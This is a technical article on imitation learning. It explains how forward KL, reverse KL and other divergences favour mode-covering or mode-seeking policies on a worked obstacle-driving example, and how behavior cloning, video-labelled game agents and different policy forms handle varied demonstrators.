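# Mode-covering and mode-seeking objectives in imitation learning from varied demonstrators

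## Imitation as closeness between two distributions of behavior

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behavior instead of maximizing a specified reward. Roboticists use it to teach robot arms to handle objects and vehicles to steer. They call the recordings demonstrations and the person or program that produced them a demonstrator. The demonstrator is usually a person at the controls, but is sometimes a motion planner or a scripted controller.

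A learner almost never copies its demonstrators perfectly, so someone has to decide which imperfect copy is closest. Statistics offers many measures of closeness, and they rank imperfect copies differently. The choice of measure matters little when the demonstrators behave alike, but when they differ in style, aims and skill, it can determine whether the learner avoids an obstacle or hits it.

### One obstacle, a hundred drivers

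Steering around an obstacle is a standard example in the field. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) used a racing driver who sometimes passes the obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, and *ODE Policy* (2026), a robot-learning paper, still uses a similar example. Suppose a hundred drivers each approach the obstacle once. Forty-nine pass on the left, forty-nine pass on the right, and two hit it.

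A *state* is everything a driver's decision can depend on at one moment, such as the car's position and speed and the obstacle's position. An *action* is what the driver does in that state, such as turning the wheel ten degrees. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions from the start of the run to its end. *Modes* are distinct clusters of behavior in the demonstrations, and here passing on the left and passing on the right are two of them.

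The *demonstrator mixture* is the distribution of behavior we get by pooling all the drivers, each weighted by their share of the data. It describes the dataset more than the drivers, because a driver with twice as many recordings gets twice the weight and nothing in the pool marks the two crashes as mistakes.

Researchers often compare policies through their *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy visits each state-action pair. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, describe this as counting the pairs in infinitely many trajectories generated by the policy. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use a version that gives later steps less weight, and rely on an older theorem that each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A learner that matches the demonstrators'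 occupancy measure therefore also matches their pooled policy.

A policy can match the pooled occupancy measure of several demonstrators without matching their trajectories. For example, suppose that on a road with two obstacles, half the drivers pass both on the left, half pass both on the right, and everyone returns to the same spot in the middle of the road in between. A policy that sees only the current state and matches the pooled occupancy measure exactly goes left or right with even odds at each obstacle. Half of its runs therefore pass the two obstacles on opposite sides, which no driver did. Ke and colleagues prove that, for every divergence in the family defined below, the divergence between trajectory distributions is at least as large as the divergence between average state-action distributions. In this example, the trajectory divergence is positive even though the state-action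 divergence is zero.

### What each divergence punishes

A divergence is a number that is zero when two distributions agree and grows as they come apart. Unlike an ordinary distance, it can change when the two distributions trade places. Write p for the demonstrator mixture and q for the learner, and let x stand for an action, a state-action pair or a whole trajectory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, comes in two directions:

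Forward KL: KL(p || q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Reverse KL: KL(q || p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

The names are for the case where training adjusts q while p stays fixed, as *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats.

Forward KL is an average over what the demonstrators do. It is infinite if they do something to which the learner gives zero probability. Where p is zero, the term vanishes whatever the learner does, so behavior the demonstrators never show raises the divergence only indirectly, by taking probability away from behavior they do show. Behavior cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, minimizes forward KL.

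Reverse KL averages over the learner's behavior. It is infinite if the learner does anything that has zero probability under the demonstrators, but it does not directly penalize leaving out a demonstrated mode. *f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) explains the contrast between the two directions of KL in terms of weights. In each direction, discrepancies add nothing to the divergence where the weighting distribution is zero.

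Forward KL is called *mode-covering* because it tends to put probability on every mode, even if that means filling the space between them. Reverse KL is called *mode-seeking* because it tends to concentrate on some modes and leave others out. Both tendencies hold under conditions discussed below.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, JS for short, compares both distributions with their midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

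JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p || m) + ½ KL(q || m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, because the midpoint of the two distributions gives some probability to every behavior that either distribution can produce. GAIL, Ho and Ermon's adversarial method, approximately minimizes this divergence. Total variation, a simpler measure, is half the sum of the absolute differences between p(x) and q(x).

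All four belong to one family. An *f-divergence* takes the *density ratio* t = p(x)/q(x), feeds it to a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result over the learner's distribution:

D_f(p || q) = Σ q(x) f(p(x) / q(x))

The choice of f determines how heavily the divergence penalizes each kind of mismatch. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) splits the sum into a region where both distributions have probability and two regions where only one does. In each of those two regions, the penalty is a fixed rate per unit of probability, and the two rates summarize what each divergence penalizes.

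| Divergence | f(t) | Rate for learner behavior that no demonstrator shows | Rate for demonstrated behavior that the learner never shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | t log t | 0 | infinite |
| Reverse KL | −log t | infinite | 0 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ [t log t − (1 + t) log((1 + t)/2)] | about 0.35 | about 0.35 |
| Total variation | half the absolute value of t − 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

(Some papers, Sason and Verdú's among them, leave out the ½ in Jensen–Shannon. Their values are twice as large, and the ranking of policies stays the same.)

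### Left, right, crash

With real drivers the probabilities are seldom exactly zero, so the infinite rates turn into large finite ones and it pays to do the arithmetic. Collapse each run to a single choice among left, right and crash. The demonstrator mixture is p = (0.49, 0.49, 0.02). Suppose the learner's policy class, the set of policies that its model form can represent, holds only two members:

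- A = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), which nearly always goes left;
- M = (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), which uses both sides and hits the obstacle 40 percent of the time.

M is a crude stand-in for a model that can reach both sides only by also covering the ground between them.

| | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.58 | **0.63** | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| M | **0.42** | 0.90 | **0.13** | **0.38** |

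(KL and Jensen–Shannon values are in nats; bold marks the closer policy.)

Forward KL is lower for M, the policy that crashes twenty times as often as the demonstrators. A's divergence comes almost entirely from neglecting the right-hand side. That term is 0.49 × log(0.49/0.01) ≈ 1.91, and the other terms reduce the total to 1.58. M's crash term is negative, 0.02 × log(0.02/0.40) ≈ −0.06, so crashing too often slightly lowers this part of the sum. M is penalized only for the probability it takes away from left and right.

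Reverse KL favors A instead. M's crashes now add 0.40 × log(0.40/0.02) ≈ 1.20 nats to its divergence, while A's neglect of the right contributes 0.01 × log(0.01/0.49) ≈ −0.04. Most of A's total comes from going left twice as often as the demonstrators, and reverse KL penalizes doubling a common behavior only lightly.

Jensen–Shannon gives the same ranking as forward KL here, but by a small margin. If M crashes 60 percent of the time and splits the rest evenly, Jensen–Shannon is lower for A (0.19, against 0.23 for M), while forward KL is still much lower for M (0.81, against 1.58 for A). The two objectives can also lead to different results in other problems. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) fitted a single round Gaussian to data from a mixture of Gaussians. Minimizing Jensen–Shannon gave a tight fit to one mode and ignored the rest, while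 minimizing forward KL gave a broad Gaussian that put a lot of probability where there were no data.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, replaces the even mixture of the two distributions with one that puts weight w on the demonstrators and 1 − w on the learner, and weights the two KL terms to match. The resulting divergence behaves like forward KL as w approaches 0 and like reverse KL as w approaches 1. In the driving example, the ordinary w = ½ favors M, but at w = 0.9 A has the lower divergence, about 0.059 against 0.066 for M.

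The example adapts a test by Ke and colleagues in which the demonstrators never crash and the one-sided policy always takes the same side, so forward KL is infinite for the one-sided policy and reverse KL is infinite for the policy that sometimes picks the third action. They computed the exact divergence of every policy in the class. Each KL direction was lowest for the same kind of policy as in the example above, and Jensen–Shannon was lowest for the same policy as forward KL. A three-by-three grid with an undesirable middle square gave the same result. When they varied how often the covering policy chose the third action, Jensen–Shannon's preferences fell between those of the two KL directions.

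None of these formulas encodes that a crash is bad. Reverse KL penalizes M only because crashing is rare among the demonstrators. If forty of the hundred drivers had hit the obstacle, M would have been close to a faithful copy of their behavior.

### When the direction does not matter

If the class also contains a third policy, p itself, then all the measures agree that p is the best policy, because it scores zero on each of them and every other policy scores above zero.

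That holds for f-divergences in general. Since f is convex, the average of f(p/q) under q is at least f of the average of p/q, which is f(1) = 0. Sason and Verdú state that when q gives some probability to everything that p does, no f-divergence is negative, and if f is strictly convex at 1, the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. For all four divergences in the table, f is strictly convex at 1.

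If the policy class contains the demonstrator mixture, and data and optimization are perfect, the mixture is the minimizer of every one of these divergences, even if it includes crashes. The direction of the divergence matters only when one of these conditions fails. Theis and colleagues make the same point about generative models, and Ghasemipour and colleagues note that behavior cloning and adversarial methods both recover the expert's policy exactly at their optimum.

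According to *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020), generative models can almost never represent the data distribution exactly, so the condition on the policy class will rarely be met. *ElevateHead* (2026) tests whether this failure does any harm, using a simulated two-dimensional obstacle task. It compares five kinds of policy that sample from a distribution of actions with one that outputs a single action and in effect averages. With one demonstrated route, there was almost no difference in success (−0.03). With two routes, the sampling policies did better by 0.72, though the interval around that figure is wide, from 0.32 to 0.93. The gap vanished when the path halfway between the two routes also reached the goal, which suggests that a limited policy class does harm when behavior between the modes fails.

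*Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024), which trains highly expressive diffusion and flow models in reinforcement learning, acknowledges that such models may weaken the mode-covering and mode-seeking tendencies, but finds that the choice of divergence direction can still affect performance in practice.

A more expressive model does not make up for missing data. Ho and Ermon observe that in a large environment, an expert's occupancy measure estimated from a finite set of demonstrations is exactly zero for most state-action pairs. A learner that matched it exactly would have to avoid every pair that nobody happened to record. Missing data is a particular problem for reverse KL, which requires the *demonstrators'* probability for whatever the learner just did, and recordings do not supply it. Forward KL can be trained with only the demonstrators' samples and the learner's own probabilities,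 which are both available. Huszár rules out reverse KL as a practical training objective because it is not even well defined between a smooth model and a bare collection of samples. Methods that use it anyway have to estimate the density ratio or query a live demonstrator.

Scarce data can also make a forward-KL learner look mode-seeking. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) reports that diffusion policies trained by behavior cloning often concentrate on a single mode for each observation. It attributes this to standard datasets, which pair each observation with just one mode. For example, a dataset may show a driver going left around the obstacle in a particular light and at a particular speed, but no driver going right in exactly that situation. A sufficiently flexible model can memorize these pairings, and the loss does not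 penalize it for doing so.

Forward and reverse KL also differ in optimization, even when training can set the three driving probabilities freely, so that the class contains the mixture and both have the same minimizer. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* gives their gradients with respect to the logits, the unnormalized log-probabilities that a network outputs. The forward KL gradient is q − p, so for a learner that starts at A, the component toward going right has size 0.48. For reverse KL, the learner's own probability multiplies each component, which reduces the size to about 0.045. For a learner that starts out going right once in ten thousand runs, the forward component is 0.49 and the reverse component is under 0.001. A learner trained with reverse KL therefore gets a very small gradient toward a mode it has nearly abandoned, and if it estimates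 that gradient from its own samples, the mode will rarely appear in them.

### Bounded and predictable

People who ask for an imitator that will not surprise them may want either of two properties. They may want it to be *bounded*, meaning that it does only what the demonstrators do, or *predictable*, meaning that an observer can foresee its behavior. An agent can easily have one property without the other.

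Strictly, boundedness only requires the learner to assign zero probability wherever the demonstrator mixture does. This is too weak for the hundred drivers, because two of them crashed, so a learner that crashes every time is still within the mixture's support. A more useful definition also limits rates, so that behavior rare among the demonstrators stays rare in the learner. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) proves a guarantee of this kind. If an event would have been unlikely had the demonstrator acted the whole time, its probability under the imitator has an upper bound. The imitator achieves this by acting only with the probability on which all its plausible models of the demonstrator agree, and otherwise handing the decision back to the demonstrator.

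*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring predictability by the entropy rate of an agent's trajectories, which is roughly how much uncertainty each new step adds for someone who has seen the earlier ones. An agent that always follows the same deterministic trajectory has an entropy rate of zero, and an observer can learn to predict it without error. The definition doesn't involve demonstrators, so a car that always stops dead in front of the obstacle is perfectly predictable, even though it isn't bounded at all, because none of the hundred drivers did that.

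For a single choice, plain entropy is an adequate measure of unpredictability. The demonstrator mixture has an entropy of 0.78 nats, A has 0.11, and M has 1.09, just short of the maximum of 1.10 for three options. M is therefore neither bounded nor predictable. A does well on both criteria, since it crashes in 1 percent of runs, half the demonstrators' rate, and an observer who bets on "left" will be right 98 percent of the time. A perfect copy of the mixture is bounded by construction, but an observer still can't reliably predict which side it will choose.

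How predictable behavior is depends largely on who is observing and what they want to foresee. In robotics, Dragan and colleagues call motion predictable when it matches an observer's expectations and legible when its early part reveals the goal, as *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) recounts. By that definition, a car that passes flawlessly on the left every time could still surprise a pedestrian who expects cars to keep right. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) focuses instead on how well people can anticipate outcomes such as performance and safety. The perfect copy is fairly predictable by that standard, because an insurer can know its 2 percent crash rate in advance without knowing which side the next car will take.

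The literature on imitation does not always distinguish boundedness from predictability. Ke and colleagues describe reverse KL's way of failing as "predictable and safe" for many tasks because the demonstrator has already shown similar trajectories. That reason supports boundedness, but predicting the car's behavior also requires knowing which side it favors. A's mirror image nearly always goes right and has exactly the same reverse KL as A, 0.63, and which of the two emerges can depend on how training was initialized. An observer could therefore learn the car's side by watching it pass ten obstacles, but not from the training objective and the demonstrations alone.

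## What behavior cloning learns from a mixed pool of demonstrators

Behavior cloning treats imitation as prediction. Given pairs of a state and the action that some demonstrator took there, the learner is trained to give that action a high probability. It needs no practice in the environment. A short derivation shows that behavior cloning minimizes forward KL and how it handles demonstrators who disagree.

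### From likelihood to forward KL

Write p(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s under the demonstrator mixture, and π(a|s) for the learner's probability. Behavior cloning looks for the policy that makes the recorded actions most likely. The likelihood is a product over all recorded pairs and its logarithm is a sum, so maximizing it amounts to minimizing the average *log loss*:

L(π) = −E[log π(a|s)]

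With unlimited data, each state appears in this average as often as the demonstrators visit it, and each action as often as they take it there. Adding and subtracting log p(a|s) splits the loss into two parts:

L(π) = E[log (p(a|s) / π(a|s))] − E[log p(a|s)]

The part with the ratio is the forward KL between the demonstrators' and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the demonstrators' states. The remaining part is the average entropy of the demonstrators' actions in each state. Training cannot change that entropy, so the policy with the lowest loss also has the lowest forward KL. Ghasemipour and colleagues use this identity to compare behavior cloning with adversarial methods. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) restates it for current robot policies and notes that it holds in the limit of infinite data.

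A perfect clone of a varied pool therefore still has a positive loss. For the hundred drivers, the loss can't fall below the mixture's entropy of 0.78 nats. The average also covers only states that demonstrators visited, so the loss doesn't specify what the learner should do in other states.

### Whole trajectories

The same objective also compares entire runs. The probability of a trajectory under a policy is a product of the starting state's probability, the policy's choices, and the environment's responses to them:

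P_π(trajectory) = ρ(s₀) × Π π(a_t|s_t) P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

Take a single demonstrator with policy π_E. The forward KL between trajectories is the average logarithm of the ratio of two such products. A car obeys the same physics whoever is driving, so the factors for the starting state and the environment's responses are identical above and below the line, and they cancel:

KL(P_E || P_π) = Σ_t E[KL(π_E(·|s_t) || π(·|s_t))]

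The average is again over the demonstrator's states, so behavior cloning minimizes forward KL between trajectories without a simulator or any knowledge of the dynamics, as Ke and colleagues show. The dynamics also cancel in reverse KL, but the average is then over the learner's states, and finding those states requires running the learner.

A pool of demonstrators complicates this, because the same person drives for the whole run. A driver's earlier actions reveal something about the later ones, so the pool's probability for the next action depends on the history as well as the current state. For a learner that sees only the current state, the trajectory divergence has an extra term that the learner can't reduce, which is the information the history adds to the state about the next action. On the road with two obstacles, where each driver passes both on the same side, this term equals log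 2, or 0.69 nats. A learner that sees the history can reduce the term to zero.

### The pooled policy

Within each state, forward KL is zero only if the learner's action probabilities equal the pool's. Suppose demonstrator i supplies a share w_i of the data, follows policy π_i, and spends a fraction d_i(s) of the time in state s. The ideal clone that sees only the state is then

π*(a|s) = Σ_i w_i d_i(s) π_i(a|s) / Σ_j w_j d_j(s)

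In each state, behavior cloning averages the demonstrators' action probabilities, weighting each person by their share of the data there, regardless of skill. If 2 percent of the recorded decisions in a state are bad, the ideal clone makes bad decisions there 2 percent of the time.

That share can differ greatly from one state to another. Suppose two of the hundred drivers are reckless and approach a bend at 150 km/h in half of their runs, while the 98 careful drivers do so in one run out of a hundred. The reckless drivers supply 2 percent of the data overall but slightly more than half of the data at that speed (0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0100, against 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098). A clone approaching the bend at 150 km/h will therefore follow the reckless drivers about half the time. Careful people often avoid dangerous states, so they may contribute little data on how to recover from them.

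Datres and colleagues note that demonstrators may act differently on the same observation because their styles differ, because several options are equally good, or because they are responding to something the recording leaves out. The log loss treats these cases alike. If some drivers braked because they saw a child the camera missed, the clone learns to brake at the pooled rate in every scene that looks the same, whether or not a child is there.

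All this describes the ideal solution. A model too limited to represent the pooled policy may blend the demonstrators' actions instead.

### Two percent reckless over a hundred decisions

Behavior cloning preserves each demonstrator's share of the decisions, but not their share of the runs. Suppose two of 100 drivers are reckless at every decision, the other 98 never are, and a run lasts 100 decisions. Suppose also that all the drivers visit the same states, so a reckless decision never takes the car anywhere a careful driver wouldn't be. The policy cloned from the pooled data then makes a reckless decision with probability 2 percent in every state.

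A clone that remembers its own earlier actions makes a reckless first decision in 2 percent of runs. Its later decisions match the first, because every recorded run was either reckless throughout or careful throughout, and the clone's history identifies which kind it is following. A memoryless clone has a 2 percent chance of choosing recklessly at each decision, regardless of what it did before, so its probability of making all 100 decisions carefully is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 percent.

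| | Clone with memory | Memoryless clone |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one reckless decision | 2% | 87% |
| Runs that are reckless throughout | 2% | practically none |
| Average reckless decisions per run | 2 | 2 |
| Log loss per run | 0.098 nats | 9.8 nats |

The memoryless clone's figure of 87 percent depends on the horizon, which is the number of decisions in a run. The figure is 18 percent for 10 decisions and nearly 100 percent for 1,000. For a clone with memory, it is 2 percent at any horizon.

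Which clone is more dangerous depends on how many reckless decisions it takes to cause a crash. If one can be enough, the memoryless clone is far worse. If it takes ten in a row, the memoryless clone will almost never crash, while the clone with memory will crash as often as the demonstrators do.

Of the memoryless clone's 9.8 nats of log loss, 9.7 come from the extra history term in the trajectory divergence. A network that conditions on the history can therefore cut its loss a hundredfold by inferring which demonstrator's run it is continuing.

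The assumption that all drivers visit the same states matters a good deal. If reckless and careful decisions instead lead to entirely separate states, the current state shows which kind of decisions came before, so the clone doesn't need to remember them. For example, a car's speed of 150 km/h is evidence of earlier reckless decisions. In this extreme case, even a memoryless clone is reckless in only 2 percent of runs. Most real tasks will fall between fully shared and fully separate states.

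### What finite data and log loss add

As with forward KL, the loss on a recorded action grows without limit as the learner's probability for that action approaches zero. The loss is 0.69 nats at a probability of one half and 13.8 nats at one in a million. Training therefore pushes the learner to keep some probability on every action in the dataset, including slips and recording errors.

Actions missing from the dataset have no such effect during training. But a designer who compares models on fresh demonstrations will prefer those that give unseen actions some probability, because a new demonstrator may do something that none of the earlier ones did. Suppose a hundred recorded runs past an obstacle include no crash. Laplace's rule, a standard way to estimate such probabilities, adds one to the count of each possible outcome. If the outcomes are left, right and crash, it puts the chance of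 a crash at 1/103, or about 1 percent. That is a reasonable forecast for the next driver, but a clone that samples its actions from these probabilities at each of a hundred obstacles has a 62 percent chance of crashing at least once.

Errors can also compound. A clone that makes a small mistake may reach a state that no demonstrator visited, where it is more likely to make another because it has no data to guide it. Suppose it makes a mistake once in a thousand decisions while it is in familiar states, and never recovers. On average, it is then off course for 4.9 decisions in a run of 100 and 18.8 in a run of 200. Doubling the length of the run nearly quadruples the number of decisions off course, and for many years the standard theory held that behavior cloning has this quadratic growth in general.

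Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the log loss does better than this if the policy class contains the expert's policy. They measure the distance between whole trajectory distributions with the squared Hellinger distance, another f-divergence, which sums (√p − √q)² over all trajectories. For a class of |Π| policies and n demonstrated trajectories, the clone's distance from the expert is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

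2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

This bound does not depend on the horizon. For a deterministic expert, the probability that the clone departs from the expert's choice at any point in a run is at most four times this distance. If log(|Π|/δ) is 10 and there are 1,000 demonstrations, at most 8 percent of runs contain a departure, whether they last a hundred decisions or ten thousand. The probability of at least one disagreement in a run is the same whether the expert or the clone chooses the actions, so a bound proved on the expert's runs also holds on the clone's. The learner must share parameters across steps, as neural networks normally do. With a separate rule for each step, log |Π| grows with the horizon, and so does the bound.

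A mixed pool, however, behaves like a stochastic expert, for which Foster and colleagues prove a weaker result. The gap in reward between clone and expert shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate in general, even one that can query the expert during training. The size of the part of the gap that shrinks at this slower rate depends on how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome. Variety in skill therefore makes it large, while variety in style adds nothing when the options work equally well, such as passing on the left or on the right.

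Their experiments fit the theory, though each used one expert and gave the imitator the expert's network architecture, which guaranteed that the policy class contained the expert. The clone's shortfall did not grow with the horizon in a simulated walking task or the Atari game Beamrider. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, and they attribute this to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy.

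The guarantee weakens when the policy class does not contain the expert. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the best available policy is at squared Hellinger distance ε² from the expert, minimizing the log loss can select a policy whose squared distance is of order ε² times the horizon, up to a ceiling. Every objective that adds up a separate loss for each step has this problem in the worst case. A different estimator avoids it in principle but requires a min-max optimization that is impractical at scale. The paper also shows, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can avoid the problem entirely for a simple class of linear models.

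One of their examples of such a mismatch is an expert who uses the full history and a model that sees only the current state. The memoryless clone in the reckless-driver example has this mismatch. A memoryless policy that is *never* reckless has a squared Hellinger distance of 0.02 from the pool, out of a possible 2, because it reproduces 98 percent of the runs. The policy with the lowest log loss, which is reckless 2 percent of the time at every decision, has a distance of 1.28. But forward KL rules out the careful policy, because that policy gives zero probability to what two drivers did. Reverse KL gives the careful policy a divergence of 0.02 nats. It rules out the policy with the lowest log loss, because most of that policy's runs mix careful and reckless decisions, which no driver did.

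### Cloning players from video

Researchers now clone the behavior of very large and varied groups of people by training on recordings of video games and computer screens. The internet holds millions of hours of such video, but most of it doesn't include the keys and buttons the person pressed. An *inverse dynamics model* infers each missing action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what someone will do next, because the action's consequences are already visible. If a "K" appears on the screen, for example, the person probably pressed K.

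OpenAI's Video PreTraining project established the approach in 2022. Its researchers trained an inverse dynamics model on a small set of Minecraft recordings with known inputs, used it to label a far larger set of internet videos, and trained a policy on the labeled videos by behavior cloning. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the policy learned long sequences of behavior such as mining diamonds. The labeling model worked only for Minecraft. *D2E* (2025) trained a general one on recordings from many games and applications, which can label YouTube videos of games absent from its training data.

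The largest effort of this kind is FDM-1, a model for operating computers. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* reports that the company trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings, used it to label 11 million hours of video, and trained FDM-1 on part of the result. The company mentions film editing, coding livestreams and game playthroughs as kinds of video available online, but does not describe the people in its dataset or how skilled they are.

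A clone trained on inferred action labels minimizes forward KL from the demonstrators' labeled behavior, which may differ from their real behavior. *Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani et al., 2026) warns that researchers often report only the overall accuracy of inverse dynamics models, which can hide failures on rare actions. In experiments on the racing game Trackmania, it traces errors to camera motion, delayed effects and the unequal frequency of key presses. Suppose the players in a mixed pool brake in 2 percent of frames. A labeler that never detects braking is still 98 percent accurate, but the clone will never learn to brake. If the labeler instead detects all real braking but also reports it in 1 percent of the other frames, the clone will brake about one and a half times as often as the players did. Standard Intelligence found that FDM-1 did better on mouse control with inferred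 labels than with contractors' recorded inputs, but improved more slowly at typing, which the company attributes to noise in the labels.

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, avoided inverse dynamics by collecting videos in which players display their controller inputs on the screen. A vision model reads the buttons with 96 percent accuracy. This pool is better documented than most. The raw collection contains 71,000 hours from 818 content creators, an average of 87 hours each, and covers more than 1,000 games. Input displays began among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, but both expert and casual players now use them. The researchers aimed for a range of skill levels but report the hours only by game and genre, so we can't tell what share of NitroGen's behavior should come from experts.

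Magne and colleagues also filtered the pool, keeping only segments with inputs in at least half of the time steps, which reduced it from 71,000 hours to 40,000. The model trained on the full pool did nothing too often, a problem the Video PreTraining researchers had also noticed. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that reproduces each behavior in proportion to its share of the data, since players spend much of their time pressing no buttons. Filtering lets researchers choose which players, and which of their behaviors, the model learns from, which the objective can't do.

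NitroGen is close to the memoryless clone of the driving example. It takes a single frame as input, because adding past frames did not help on the researchers' tasks, and produces 16 actions at a time. But those tasks measured whether the model achieved a goal, which it can do without keeping to one player's style. NitroGen's training loss is flow matching rather than the log loss, but the two have the same ideal solution. FDM-1 is at the other extreme, with a context of a million tokens that holds about 100 minutes of video, compared with six seconds for Video PreTraining's agent. Other things being equal, a longer context gives the model more evidence of whose behavior it is continuing.

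Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, chose their demonstrators more narrowly. Their 8,300 hours come from experienced players, who recorded only active play but differed in style, hardware and mouse sensitivity. The team did not balance the games, so popular ones have more weight. Giving the model its own earlier actions as input made its play more humanlike, in that it holds an action for several frames before switching. But with little data, the model tended to repeat its previous action instead of responding to the screen. This problem diminished as the dataset grew.

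To deal with compounding error, Yue and colleagues also had a person watch the model play, take over when it got stuck, and steer it back to a normal situation. They added only the person's actions to the training data, and these corrections make up less than 1 percent of it. Compression also caused some of the model's trouble. The training videos were compressed but the live game's images were not, so a model with excellent training results could play badly even though the two kinds of images looked the same to a human.

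*Player-1* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that demonstrations still cover only a limited part of what an agent may encounter in an open-ended game. On 300 Minecraft tasks, NitroGen succeeded in none of its attempts and the model from Yue and colleagues in 0.29 percent. The comparison puts NitroGen at a disadvantage, because it cannot follow instructions and learned mostly from games played with a controller. More informatively, the paper's own 9-billion-parameter model succeeded in 10.5 percent of attempts after cloning and in 38.3 percent after further reinforcement learning in 16 artificial games. That training let the model learn from states it had reached itself, but it also supplied rewards, so the gain does not show how much of the clone's weakness came from unfamiliar states.

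## How the form of the policy decides between averaging behaviors and keeping them apart

An ideal clone reproduces every behavior as often as it appears in the pooled demonstrations. How close a real clone comes depends on its policy class. A network that outputs a single steering angle cannot represent "left or right", so it outputs an angle in between. Other kinds of network can keep the two sides apart when trained on the same demonstrations.

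### Why squared error averages

Suppose the drivers who pass on the left steer about 10 degrees left, those who pass on the right steer about 10 degrees right, and the two who crash go roughly straight. Steering angles within each group have a standard deviation of 1 degree, and any car that steers less than 5 degrees either way hits the obstacle.

A regression policy outputs one action per state, and training minimizes the average squared difference between that action and the recorded ones. If the recorded actions a have mean m, the error of an output μ splits into two parts:

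E[(a − μ)²] = Var(a) + (m − μ)²

Training can't change the variance, so the best output is the mean. Here the mean is zero degrees, and the policy drives into the obstacle every time.

Squared error is also a special case of forward KL. A Gaussian policy outputs a bell curve over actions with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and its log loss is

−log π(a|s) = (a − μ)² / (2σ²) + log σ + constant

With σ fixed, minimizing the log loss is equivalent to minimizing squared error. If training also sets σ, the best curve has the mean and variance of the pooled actions. For the drivers, the mean is zero and the standard deviation is 9.95 degrees. A policy that samples from this curve crashes in 38 percent of runs and is almost identical to policy M from the first example, which crashed in 40 percent of runs.

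With the same class of policies, reverse KL favors a narrow curve that covers only one side. This policy has a divergence of log(1/0.49), or 0.71 nats, and almost never crashes. The usual warning about forward KL is therefore correct for Gaussian policies. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same example of a Gaussian policy that averages left and right and hits the obstacle. Datres and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, which can often reach the same point with its elbow in different positions. Averaging the joint angles from two of those positions may give a position that doesn't reach the point.

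Some systems instead minimize absolute error, which makes the median the best output. This makes no difference for the hundred drivers, whose median action is also straight ahead. But if 60 percent of drivers went left and 40 percent went right, the median would be a left turn of roughly 9 degrees, while the mean would be 2 degrees left. Absolute error is the log loss of a Laplace distribution, so in this second case a forward-KL learner follows the majority.

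### Bins, mixtures and nearest samples

One remedy is to divide the range of actions into bins and have the network output a probability for each bin. The drivers' actions then form two peaks with very little between them. However, the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of action dimensions, as Bhaskar, Tokekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM*. An arm with seven joints and 20 bins per joint has 20⁷ combinations, or about 1.3 billion. Predicting each joint independently avoids this but can mix actions from different modes. If half the demonstrators turn two joints left and half turn both right, independent predictions turn them in opposite directions half the time. Predicting the joints in sequence, each conditioned on the earlier ones, solves that problem but takes longer.

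A mixture policy outputs several Gaussians and a weight for each. Three Gaussians are enough to represent the hundred drivers almost perfectly, including the two who crash. If there are fewer Gaussians than modes, at least one Gaussian may have to cover two modes, and the policy will again average them. Behavior transformers combine bins with regression by choosing a cluster of similar actions and then adding a correction. Bhaskar and colleagues note that both mixtures and behavior transformers can lose modes and train unstably.

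Their own method generates several candidate actions for each demonstration and moves only the nearest one toward it, so every demonstration attracts a candidate. The basic loss doesn't penalize the other candidates for being far from every demonstration. In this respect the method resembles forward KL. It can still produce midpoints, a problem they attribute to earlier versions that compared each candidate with only one demonstration.

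### Latent codes and how regularization erases modes

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) gives the policy an extra input called a latent code. During training, an encoder produces the code from the state and the demonstrated action, and a decoder uses the code to reconstruct the action. The code can record, for example, that a driver went left, so the decoder doesn't have to average over different drivers' actions. At deployment the policy has no demonstrated action to encode, so it draws a code at random from a distribution called the prior.

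The random codes have to resemble those the decoder learned from, so the training loss is the reconstruction error plus β times the KL divergence between the encoder's codes and the prior. This divergence compares codes and is separate from the forward and reverse KL between demonstrators and learner.

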